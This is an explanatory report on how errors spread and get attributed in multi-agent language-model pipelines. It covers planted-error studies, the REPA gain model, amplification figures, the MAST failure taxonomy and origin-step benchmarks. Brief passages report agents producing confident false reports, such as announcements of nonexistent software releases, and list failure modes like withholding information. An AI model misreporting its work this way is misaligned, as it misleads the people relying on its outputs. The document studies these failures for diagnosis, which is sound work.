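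With hᵢ as the score of agent i in a chain of L agents, the study measures change in three ways:

relative propagation: ρᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁) / hᵢ₋₁

cumulative change: Γ = h_L − h₁

amplification factor: A = h_L / h₁

The published formula for ρᵢ adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Negative values of ρᵢ and Γ, and values of A below 1, mean that the score fell. Relative propagation can exaggerate small changes when the starting score is low. A rise from 0.02 to 0.04 gives ρᵢ = 100%, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.42 gives 5%.

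| Measure | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| First agent's hallucination score | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| Last agent's hallucination score | 0.345 | 0.272 |
| Cumulative change | −0.067 | −0.150 |
| Amplification factor | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| First agent's factual accuracy | 0.795 | 0.789 |
| Last agent's factual accuracy | 0.790 | 0.769 |

Hallucination scores fell along the chain, but so did factual accuracy. A single agent scored 0.792 for accuracy and a system that retrieved documents before answering scored 0.815, both higher than the three-agent chain. One reason may be that agents removed or damaged true claims along with false ones. When Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims between agents, they classified 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened and 21.3% as preserved hallucinations. A further 7.3% got worse, 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% had been true until an agent distorted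 or removed them. Deleting a claim with an above-average hallucination score lowers the output's hallucination score, even if the claim is true.

The fall in the scores could also reflect a change of model instead of the benefit of revision, because GPT-5.3 seems to have always written first and Llama third in the main runs. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for first agents, and Llama's equals the average for third agents, both to six decimal places. A separate test varied the order. With Llama last, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271, depending on the order of the other two models. With GPT-5.3 last, it was 0.326 or 0.338. GPT-5.3 thus scored 0.08 to 0.09 lower in third place than in first, which suggests that revision accounts for a little over half of the 0.150 fall.

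### Why errors persisted in one study and faded in the other

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Even without checks, 39.3% of the planted financial errors were missing from the final reports. The studies also use different measures. A survival rate follows particular errors, whereas a hallucination score averages all claims, so it can fall while one serious error survives.

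The remaining difference most likely comes from what the later agents could see and work out. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question, and a model usually knows a good deal about photosynthesis. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, the later agents never saw the filings, so they had little basis for correcting a company's costs.

Bu and colleagues had four agents solve maths problems in sequence by extracting the information, setting up the calculation, computing the result and formatting the answer. The researchers planted a wrong result in the first agent's message and varied how many of the later agents also saw the original problem. They used 120 problems and four models, with a matched clean run for every setting. The table gives accuracy with the planted error as a share of accuracy in the clean run.

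| Model | Later agents saw only the previous message | All later agents also saw the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 37% | 69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 71% |
| Phi-4 | 23% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 96% |

Llama's results are not very informative, because it solved only 20% of the problems in the clean run when later agents couldn't see the problem, and the planted error had no detectable effect on it. The difference was large for the other models, and extra text alone didn't explain it. When the researchers replaced every word of the problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B kept only 22% of its clean accuracy.

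Showing the problem to just the first agent after the error brought most of the benefit. On Qwen3-14B, it raised the share from 37% to 76% and added about 60 tokens to a run of about 918. Letting all later agents see the problem also helped clean runs, which had no planted error, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy on them from 57% to 87%. In this four-agent setup, the researchers could show that access helped planted runs more than clean ones for only two of the four models.

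They also added an inspector to look for errors. Accuracy was 36 to 61 percentage points higher when the inspector could see the original problem than when it couldn't. Without the problem, the inspector changed none of the results on the two Qwen models, and when there were no errors to find, it lowered accuracy by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama. The firm's reviewer doesn't see the filing, just as this inspector didn't see the problem, so giving it the filing would probably help more than improving its instructions.

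*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studied single handoffs in which the receiving agent had enough evidence to correct its peer, and found that the agent still shifted towards the peer's wrong answer. The firm should therefore plant errors again after giving an agent the filing, to test whether the agent uses it.

### What planted errors leave out

A survival rate doesn't measure how often the firm's agents make errors. If the reader misreads 3% of figures, as in its test, and 60% of misreadings survive, then 1.8% of figures end up wrong in the final text. But the 60% was measured on planted errors, and real misreadings may be more plausible. If 90% of those survive, 2.7% of figures end up wrong. Comparing the size and type of the planted errors with the reader's 15 known mistakes would give some idea of which estimate is closer.

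Wrong figures are only one kind of error. In one collection of failed runs, Wang and colleagues traced 35 failures to wrong decisions, 25 to fabrications and 10 to observations that an agent misread or failed to use. An experiment that alters only numbers in a message provides little evidence about what happens when an orchestrator assigns the wrong task. In 26 of the 95 failed runs they studied overall, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. Planting one error at a time would miss such combinations. Branching workflows give an error more routes to spread, which a test on a straight line of agents doesn't cover.

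Some failures would never occur to anyone planning a test. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) documents eight weeks of incidents in an agent system in daily use. The problems that stayed hidden longest were in the gaps between parts of the system, such as between the stored code and the running version, rather than in the complex components. In four incidents, models turned material such as error logs and outdated alerts into confident false reports, including announcements of software releases that didn't exist. Once the firm has found such a failure, it can add it to its list of errors to plant. It could also test the nine-month footnote by choosing filings with unequal periods, but only after someone has noticed that unequal periods are a problem.

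## Predicting how errors spread in branching workflows

In a straight line of agents, a planted error has only one route to the final text. Suppose the firm adds a second analyst, so the reader sends its figures to two agents. The cost analyst computes the change in costs, the margin analyst computes costs as a share of revenue, and the writer combines their results. The firm plants errors in the reader's message and finds that each analyst passes on half of them.

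Suppose two analyst agents receive the same errors and each passes 50% of them on to a writer agent. The share that reaches the final text depends on how often the analysts pass on the same errors and how the writer combines their results. If the writer repeats every wrong claim it gets, an error survives whenever at least one analyst passes it on. The survival rate is then 50% if the analysts always pass on the same errors, 75% if each passes on errors independently of the other, and 100% if they never pass on the same one. If the writer uses a claim only when both analysts' results support it, the rates in those three cases are 50%, 25% and zero.

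The survival rate also depends on where the error starts. An error in the reader's message has two routes to the writer, while an error in the margin analyst's message has one. If the reviewer can return a draft, each extra round can also remove the error or make it worse. Measuring a separate rate for every starting point and number of rounds takes many runs. The firm could instead measure how each agent responds to a changed input and calculate the survival rates from those measurements.

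### Propagation gain

An agent's propagation gain is the size of the change in its output divided by the size of the input change that caused it. A gain of 0 means the agent removed the change, a gain of 1 means it passed the change on at full size, and a higher gain means it enlarged the change. A judge measures the size of a change by comparing two versions of a message and scoring the difference from 0 (none) to 1.

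Suppose the text extracted from the filing contains an error that the judge scores as a change of 0.4. Leaving out the reviewer for now, the change might spread like this:

| Agent | Change in input | Gain | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Cost analyst | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Margin analyst | 0.32 | 0.9 | 0.288 |
| Writer | (0.16 + 0.288) / 2 = 0.224 | 1 | 0.224 |

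The writer gives the two analysts equal weight, so the change in its input is the average of the changes in their outputs. The gain of the whole system is 0.224 / 0.4, or 0.56.

Adding up the contributions of the two routes gives the same answer, 0.56. The route through the cost analyst contributes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.20, where the second 0.5 is the writer's weight, and the route through the margin analyst contributes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.36. Separating the routes also makes repairs easy to compare. Halving the cost analyst's gain would lower the system's gain to 0.46, and halving the margin analyst's would lower it to 0.38. Halving the reader's would lower it to 0.28, because both routes pass through the reader.

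The firm could also change the weights. If the writer gave the cost analyst 80% of the weight, the system's gain would be 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 0.46. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) applies a similar idea to groups of agents that must reach a consensus even though some may be faulty. Its protocol gives more weight to messages from agents that seem more credible.

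### How REPA estimates the gains

*From Local Errors to System Failures* introduced Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents (REPA), which does this calculation with measured values. Like the earlier experiments, it uses matched runs, one clean and one with a planted error. For every agent, a judge compares the two versions of the input and the two versions of the output, and gives each comparison a score from 0 to 1 on four channels: factual errors, hallucinations, faithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task. The clean run doesn't have to be correct, because the scores measure how much the planted error changed the content.

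REPA then estimates two matrices for each agent. The input-assembly map, A, converts changes in the messages and documents an agent receives into a change in its combined input. In the example, the writer's A contains the two weights of 0.5. The agent-response map, M, converts the change in the input into a change in the output. With one channel, M is just the gain, and with four it is a table of 16 numbers. Some of these numbers measure how one channel of the input affects a different channel of the output, as when an irrelevant passage in the input leads to a factual error in the output.

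change in input = A × changes in what the agent receives

change in output = M × change in input

The researchers fit both maps by ridge regression, which chooses the entries that best predict the measured changes but penalises large entries, so that a few unusual runs don't produce extreme values. They also require every entry to be zero or positive.

REPA handles loops by unrolling them, which means treating every call to an agent as a separate step. This works for any fixed number of rounds. If the reviewer returns the draft once, the graph contains a first writer step, a reviewer step and a second writer step, each with its own maps. Suppose the reviewer passes the 0.224 change back in full and the second writer step has a gain of 0.5. The final change is 0.112, and the system's gain is 0.28.

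Finally, REPA takes the measured change at the point where the error entered and works through the steps in order, using its own predictions for everything downstream. In matrix form:

predicted final change = C (I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ) M B × original change

M contains the response maps of all the steps, B specifies where the error enters, and C selects the final output. W combines one handoff with the receiving agent's response, and L is the number of handoffs on the longest route. The sum resembles the one for absorbing Markov chains, but W contains gains instead of probabilities, and the sum is finite because an unrolled graph has no loops. In the example, only W² links the reader to the writer, and the entry for that pair is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.7. Multiplying by the reader's gain of 0.8 gives 0.56 again.

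Errors in the estimates spread by the same arithmetic. If REPA's estimate of the change in the reader's output is 0.05 too low, its prediction for the final text will be 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 too low. An error in the writer's map carries over to the final prediction in full.

The biggest simplification is the assumption that the effects of separate changes add together. A real writer might notice a disagreement when only one of the two analysts has a wrong figure, but notice nothing when both have it. Two wrong messages could then do far more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. REPA partly accounts for this by fitting separate coefficients for errors that enter through shared input and errors that enter at a single agent.

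### How well the predictions matched

The researchers tested REPA on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three Qwen models and six workflows: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop with a fixed number of rounds, and a mesh. They fitted the maps on one set of questions and made predictions for another.

Three simpler models, fitted for comparison, predict the final change directly from the original one without using the steps in between. The scalar model multiplies all four channels by one number, the diagonal model multiplies each channel by its own number, and direct regression uses a full matrix. The table gives the results for each Qwen model.

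| Measure and model | Scalar | Diagonal | Direct regression | REPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Rank correlation, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Mean absolute error, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mean absolute error, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
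| Mean absolute error, Qwen3.5-122B | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The rank correlation compares the predicted order of the test conditions, from least to most sensitive, with the observed order. It is 1 when the two orders match exactly. REPA averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for direct regression. The mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and observed changes. REPA did only slightly better than direct regression on this measure. An error of 0.22 to 0.24 is large on a scale from 0 to 1, and in the worked example it would be as big as the predicted change. The firm could use REPA to decide which of two weak points to deal with first, but not to forecast how much the final text will change.

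The comparison with direct regression probably overstates REPA's advantage. The researchers fitted one direct regression to all the planted errors in a workflow, whether the error reached every agent through shared input or entered at one agent. REPA takes into account how the error entered, which strongly affects the outcome. Some of its advantage in ranking may therefore come from that information rather than from following the error step by step. Fitting a separate direct regression for each kind of entry would test this. The judge also received a description of the planted error when it scored these runs, which may have influenced its scores.

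The researchers built ErrPropBench-10 to test REPA on a wider range of subjects. It has 150 questions in each of ten settings, including DNA, the Roman Empire, blockchain and three existing sets of multi-step questions. The rank correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. The mean absolute error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49, and the two measures didn't always agree. On photosynthesis, for example, REPA ranked the conditions well (0.82) but its predictions were off by 0.39 on average. Predictions tended to be more accurate on subjects where the model answered more questions correctly, but with only ten settings, this correlation (−0.55) could be due to chance.

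REPA also needs a lot of data. The researchers settled on about 100 measurements per agent because the range of their estimates was then only 19–24% as wide as with five measurements. Sampling theory predicts this narrowing for any average (√(5/100) ≈ 0.22), so the same rule should apply to whatever the firm measures.

The experiments don't test whether the maps can predict the effect of a new workflow before the firm builds it, as in the calculations above about halving a gain. That would be their most attractive use, but the researchers fitted new maps for every workflow, and an agent may respond differently when its neighbours change. The firm should treat such a calculation as a suggestion of what to try, then test the new version by planting errors in it.

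### Sensitivity and the probability of failure

A gain of 0.56 means that, on average, 56% of the size of a change reaches the final answer, not that 56% of errors make the answer wrong. An agent with a gain of 0.5 might halve every change, or it might pass on half of the changes in full and remove the rest. The second is more likely for a misread figure, because the analyst either uses the 98 or doesn't.

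The size of a change also doesn't determine its importance. Replacing 88 with 98 changes one digit but makes the sentence false, while a new opening phrase could change half the words and leave it true. REPA's judge scores differences in content, not in wording alone, but even a large difference in content may not affect the answer the client asked for. Like a survival rate, a gain measures only what happens after an error enters, not how often errors occur.

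When a planted error reached all agents through their shared input, accuracy averaged across six workflows fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model had the highest accuracy in every workflow without the error, but still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input.

For the firm, this limits the benefit of giving the filing to more agents. More agents should help when the reader misreads a correct filing. But if the program that converts the filing to text has already turned the 88 into 98, all the agents will have the same wrong figure, and their agreement will make it look more reliable, so at least one check should use the original page image.

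### Choosing an agent to repair

REPA's researchers also used the idea in reverse, to find the agent where a fault began. They fitted a separate, simpler model that measures how much each agent's work deteriorates and subtracts the part attributable to its upstream agents. Suppose the reader's work deteriorates by 0.5 and the analyst's by 0.6, and the reader's decline accounts for 0.5 of the analyst's. The remainder is 0.5 for the reader and 0.1 for the analyst, so the firm should start with the reader, even though the analyst's work deteriorated more.

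In a test with Qwen2.5-14B, this method found the faulty agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for picking the biggest change, and it cut the false positive rate from 23% to 5%. But the researchers always disabled the agent that writes the first answer, and made it produce an obvious placeholder. The method checks only whether each agent produced something substantial, so it would miss a reader agent that sends 98 instead of 88 but still appears to be doing its job.

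Knowing which agent to help can also save tokens. In another experiment, the researchers retrieved evidence for each question and gave it only to an agent that REPA had selected. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. Compared with giving the evidence to every agent, it used only 55–60% as many tokens and was 4 points more accurate on the largest model, but it was 2 points less accurate on the smallest and fell further behind on Qwen2.5-14B.

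### What the 17.2-fold error amplification measures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised agents 4.4 times. Neither figure is a ratio of failure rates. Both also appear in a 2026 revision of the paper.

The study compared five arrangements on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first was a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator directed the agents and checked their work. In the decentralised arrangement, the agents debated one another. The hybrid arrangement combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents.

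If E is the share of tasks a system fails, the plain ratio is:

failure ratio = E for several agents / E for one agent

E can't be more than 1, so this ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the single agent's failure rate. The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks on average, which limits the ratio to 1 / 0.534, or about 1.87. For the ratio to reach 17.2, the single agent would have to fail less than 6% of tasks. The last column of the table can be calculated from the success rates.

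| Arrangement | Success rate | Average turns | Reported amplification | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues distinguish the two measures in the revision. They put the failure ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3, somewhat higher than these averages imply. The 17.2 and 4.4 are "trace-level" factors, which they estimate by analysing the tokens in the agents' traces. They describe the factor as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, but they give no formula for it.

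That description is hard to reconcile with the study's other results. Independent agents have the highest factor, yet the study reports no coordination failures among them, because they never communicated. Their factual error rate was only 4.6% higher than the single agent's, in relative terms. In the three arrangements where an orchestrator or other agents checked an agent's work, the rate was on average 22.7% lower than the single agent's.

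The factor also did little to explain performance. In a regression with other measures such as efficiency and the number of messages, its direct effect on success was not statistically significant (p = 0.658). Any effect would be hard to separate from the other differences between arrangements, because the researchers used a single value per arrangement for all six benchmarks.

On the study's finance benchmark, using several agents reduced failures. The single agent failed 65% of the tasks, independent agents about 45% and centralised agents 37%. So the firm shouldn't multiply its reader's 3% error rate by 17.2 and expect half of its sentences to be wrong.

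### Which arrangements withstand a faulty agent

In an early comparison, hierarchical systems were the most resilient to faulty agents. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, of which two were linear, two flat and two hierarchical. In linear systems, messages go one way along a line. In flat systems, all agents talk to one another, and in hierarchical systems, a higher-level agent oversees the others. The tasks were programming, maths, translation and judging texts, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

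The researchers created faults either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it would make hard-to-spot errors or by altering a fifth of the lines or sentences in every message the agent sent. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, 10.5% in flat ones and 23.7% in linear ones. This ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault.

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the higher-level agent, which sees several agents' answers to the same problem. This suggests that duplicated work may matter more than the hierarchy. If the firm put a manager above its reader, analyst and writer, the manager would still see only one reading of the filing. A second reader would give the manager another reading to compare, although both readers might miss the same things.

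The comparison has other weaknesses. The linear and flat groups each included a system that could only write code, the task that faults damaged most. That may exaggerate the advantage of hierarchies, although it doesn't explain why linear systems did worse than flat ones. In the hierarchical systems, the researchers corrupted a lower-level agent (a debater in one, a solver in the other) but never the judge or critic above it, so the results don't show what happens when an orchestrator misunderstands the task.

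Planted errors occasionally improved the results, by up to 12.1% in a debate system that used GPT-3.5 to judge texts. So a small drop in performance after a planted error doesn't prove that the agents noticed and corrected it.

A weak orchestrator may do less harm than expected. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised systems on a web research benchmark. With models from each of three companies, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 2 to 5 points higher than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. These differences are small for a test of 100 questions, and results for less capable models may not apply to faulty ones.

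Results also depend on the type of fault, and a wrong figure in a message is only one type. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) plant a broader set of faults in multi-agent systems. Zhou and colleagues describe faulty communication as one part of the MAS-FIRE fault classification. A hierarchy that copes well with one faulty worker could do badly if the orchestrator's instructions never arrive.

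The REPA experiments suggest that the amount of communication matters when the shared input is wrong. With Qwen2.5-14B, altering the input cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh and from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. A firm that compared the two designs only by their accuracy on clean input would therefore choose the mesh, the more fragile of the two.

Even without planted errors, no arrangement was best for every task in Kim and colleagues' study. Several agents had success rates 57–81% higher, in relative terms, than a single agent on the finance benchmark, but 39–70% lower on a planning benchmark set in Minecraft. The researchers suggest this is because agents could research news, filings and operations in parallel for the finance questions, whereas each crafting step in Minecraft depended on the one before. The firm's chain handles financial material, but its steps are sequential,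 so it may have more in common with the Minecraft tasks.

Kim and colleagues overstate the evidence for their suggestion that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, which they call their most robust finding. The threshold comes from an interaction between the single agent's success rate and the number of agents, and that interaction was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for results from the same benchmark being related. The single agent's success rate remained significant on its own, but this shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for several. The firm would learn more by giving one agent each filing and the whole task, then comparing its sentences with the chain's on the same old filings, with and without planted errors.

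## Finding where a failed run went wrong

The firm knows where a planted error starts because it put the error there. When an ordinary run ends with a wrong sentence, the firm has to find the step to repair using only the trace. A list of the ways such runs usually fail gives it some idea of what to look for.

### The MAST list of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents one such list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Six experts read 150 traces from five open-source frameworks whose agents wrote programs or solved maths problems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines. The experts started without fixed categories, named the failures they saw, and continued until new traces showed no new kinds of failure. The final list has 14 failure modes in three groups.

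Three annotators then labelled 15 of the traces in rounds of five and revised the definitions as they went. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.88 is high, but it comes from a handful of traces and from people who had spent about ten hours settling their disagreements. People with only the written definitions would probably agree less.

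Cemri and colleagues then used OpenAI's o1 language model to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. On a test set, the model matched the experts on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which is high because most failure modes are absent from most traces. About one in six of the failures the model reported were wrong, and it missed almost a quarter of those the experts had marked. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges can disagree about the exact type of failure even when they see the same response and the same correct answer.

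| Group | Failure mode | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the agent's role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.35%) | Acting against the agent's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
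| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | No verification, or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they must be shares of all failure labels. A run can have several labels, so the table doesn't give the share of runs with each failure. The figures come from the latest version of the paper. Some later work still quotes older figures. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three groups.

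MAST can help a team choose a repair. In ChatDev, which simulates a software company, one agent sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive agent had agreed. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4%. Adding a step that checked the program against the original objective raised the success rate by 15.6%.

### What research traces can't establish about deployed systems

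The firm should expect repeated steps to make up less than 16% of its own failures, because its script runs each agent only once unless the reviewer returns a draft.

The shares also depend on which frameworks the researchers chose. AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT produced more than three quarters of the 1,642 traces. On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and in alignment between agents, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Newer models might also change the shares, since the traces mostly came from GPT-4o and other models of that period.

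Cemri and colleagues included no commercial systems. They tried the agent platform Manus but left it out because they could not get full records of its runs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that in the systems they did include, the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace, and that three of the 14 failure modes don't arise when each agent keeps its own context. One of the three is step repetition, the most common mode in the table.

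Even with a correct label, the firm may not know what to repair. In the run with the misread 98, an annotator would probably mark the reviewer's approval as incomplete verification. The misreading fits none of the 14 modes well, because MAST concentrates on failures that better design or coordination could address. Wang and colleagues assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs, then traced the causes to 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications, 6 corrupted handoffs, 4 misread observations and 2 defective task descriptions. Better instructions for the verifier would be a poor remedy for many of these.

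### The origin step

The origin step is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal version. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run τ with a mistake at step t, replace that step with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps change. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake is decisive if the new run succeeds:

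Δₜ = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0, and otherwise Δₜ = 0

origin step = the smallest t for which Δₜ = 1

The firm can test this by replay. It takes the saved messages from the failed run, replaces one of them, and runs the remaining agents again. For the misread 98, the four possible replays would probably go like this:

| Message replaced | Replacement | Agents run again | Result | Repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
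| Reader's 80 and 98 | 80 and 88 | Analyst, writer, reviewer | "Costs rose by 10%" | Yes |
| Analyst's 22.5% | 10% | Writer, reviewer | "Costs rose by 10%" | Yes |
| Writer's "more than a fifth" | "Costs rose by 10%" | Reviewer | Draft returned, because it doesn't match the analyst's 22.5% | No |
| Reviewer's approval | A rejection | Writer, reviewer | "More than a fifth" again | No |

The reader's step is the earliest one where a correction makes the new run succeed, so the failure originated there. The firm needs a reference answer for this test, both to write the corrections and to score the new runs.

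Replacing the analyst's message also repairs the run, although the analyst calculated correctly from the information it had. A successful repair therefore does not prove that the replaced step was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only steps that someone has already judged to be mistakes.

Another problem with their definition is that it also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". Suppose the reader misspells the company's name, which does no harm, and the analyst then divides by the wrong year's costs. If the firm corrected the spelling and every later step, the run would succeed, and the misspelling would count as the origin of the failure. A replay avoids this by letting the later agents run normally, so the analyst can still make its mistake.

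### Why replays can disagree

Agents vary from run to run, so a single replay can succeed by luck. Take the run in which the analyst warns that last year's figure covers nine months and the writer omits the warning. Suppose the firm reruns the writer and reviewer 20 times without changing anything, and 6 of the final texts include the warning. The firm then corrects the writer's draft and reruns only the reviewer 20 times, and 18 of the final texts include the warning. The correction raised the success rate from 30% to 90%, an increase of 60 percentage points, give or take about 24.

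The origin can also depend on how often a repair has to work to count. Suppose rewording the analyst's warning as an instruction ("do not compare these years without adjusting for length") raises the success rate to 60%. The origin is the analyst's step if the firm counts repairs that work more than half the time, but the writer's step if it requires 80%.

*DoVer* (2025) found that different changes could each rescue the same failed run, and it concludes that blaming a single step or agent often makes little sense. We can choose the earliest step by convention, but it isn't always the best one to repair. For the misread 98, the firm might prefer to give the reviewer the filing, since the reviewer could then also catch mistakes by the analyst and the writer.

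*DoVer* tests each explanation of a failure by changing a message to correct the suspected error and running the system again. This fixed 18–28% of failed runs on two sets of general assistant questions and 49% on a set of maths problems. The researchers changed only the orchestrator's text messages, so they could not help an agent that lacked the right tool. An unsuccessful repair is therefore weak evidence against the explanation being tested.

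Sometimes correcting one step is not enough. Suppose the reader misreads 88 as 98 and the writer independently writes "fell" instead of "rose". If the writer repeats its mistake in every replay, correcting either step alone leaves the sentence false, so the firm would have to correct both to find the cause. The number of pairs to try rises from 6 in a run of four steps to 528 in a run of 33. Such combinations seem to be common, given how often Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault in their failed runs.

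### Asking a model to find the step

Replays are slow, so researchers have tried giving a language model the trace and asking it to name the step where the run went wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Who&When, a dataset they built from 184 failed runs on general assistant questions. The runs came from one hand-crafted system and 126 algorithm-generated ones. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They judged whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed by reading the trace, without replaying the run.

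The researchers tried three methods. In the first, the model read the whole trace at once. In the second, it read one step at a time until it reported a mistake. In the third, it judged which half of the trace contained the mistake and repeated this on the chosen half until one step remained.

The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step. On the hand-crafted system, whose runs were longer, no method found the right step more than 8.77% of the time. Identifying the agent is easier because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, an agent may act many times in one run, and picking any of its steps gives the right agent.

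Models built for the task did better in 2026. *ASCon* (2026) found the faulty agent in 81.6% of cases and the faulty step in 63.9%, using averages that give each group of cases equal weight. It used a different test set of coding, maths and agent tasks, so the 63.9% isn't comparable with the 14.2% on Who&When. *StepFinder* (2026) used Who&When and beat the strongest method based on a language model by 9.5% on the algorithm-generated runs and by more than 200% on the hand-crafted ones. Both gains are relative, and the second starts from a low base. Tripling the 8.77% from 2025, for example, would give only 26%.

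Some of the remaining errors may come from the labels. Wang and colleagues searched all the Who&When traces for crashes. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels for these 25 runs attribute the failure to the orchestrator in 4 and to other agents, mostly the one that browses the web, in 21. Some of those labels may still be right, since a browsing mistake could have made failure inevitable before the crash. But a method that correctly identified the crash as the cause would get no credit, because only agents appear in the labels.

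### When experts mark different steps

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that each failure has one correct origin. It introduces MP-Bench, a set of 289 runs. Of these, 169 come from the same hand-crafted system used in Who&When and average 33 steps. The other 120 come from automatically generated systems and average 8 steps.

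The researchers hired three experts after interviews and a trial. Each expert went through every run alone, judged whether each step was a failure, explained each failure and described what the agent should have done. Nobody asked them to reach a consensus. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as a failure, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%.

Some of these disagreements are about strategy. One expert may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code. But the figures don't measure disagreement about the origin step as Zhang and colleagues define it, because the experts' task was to mark every incorrect action, whether or not correcting it would have rescued the run. Two experts could agree on the origin of a failure and disagree about ten minor mistakes. Some steps that only one expert marked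 may also be mistakes that the other two overlooked, which a discussion could have revealed.

MP-Bench scores a model on how it ranks the steps. The model analyses each run several times, and the steps it names most often go to the top. A measure called normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, compares this ranking with the experts' votes. In its simpler form, each step earns its number of votes, v, divided by a discount that grows with its position, i, in the ranking:

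DCG = Σ vᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

nDCG = DCG of the model's ranking / DCG of the best possible ranking

Suppose three experts marked step A, two marked step B and one marked step C. The best ranking is A, B, C, with a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. A model that ranks B first, A second and an unmarked step third gets 2 + 1.89 + 0 = 3.89. Its nDCG is 3.89 / 4.76, or 0.82.

The table shows results for the top five steps under a stricter version of the measure, which gives more weight to steps that several experts marked.

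| Ranking by | Hand-crafted system | Generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
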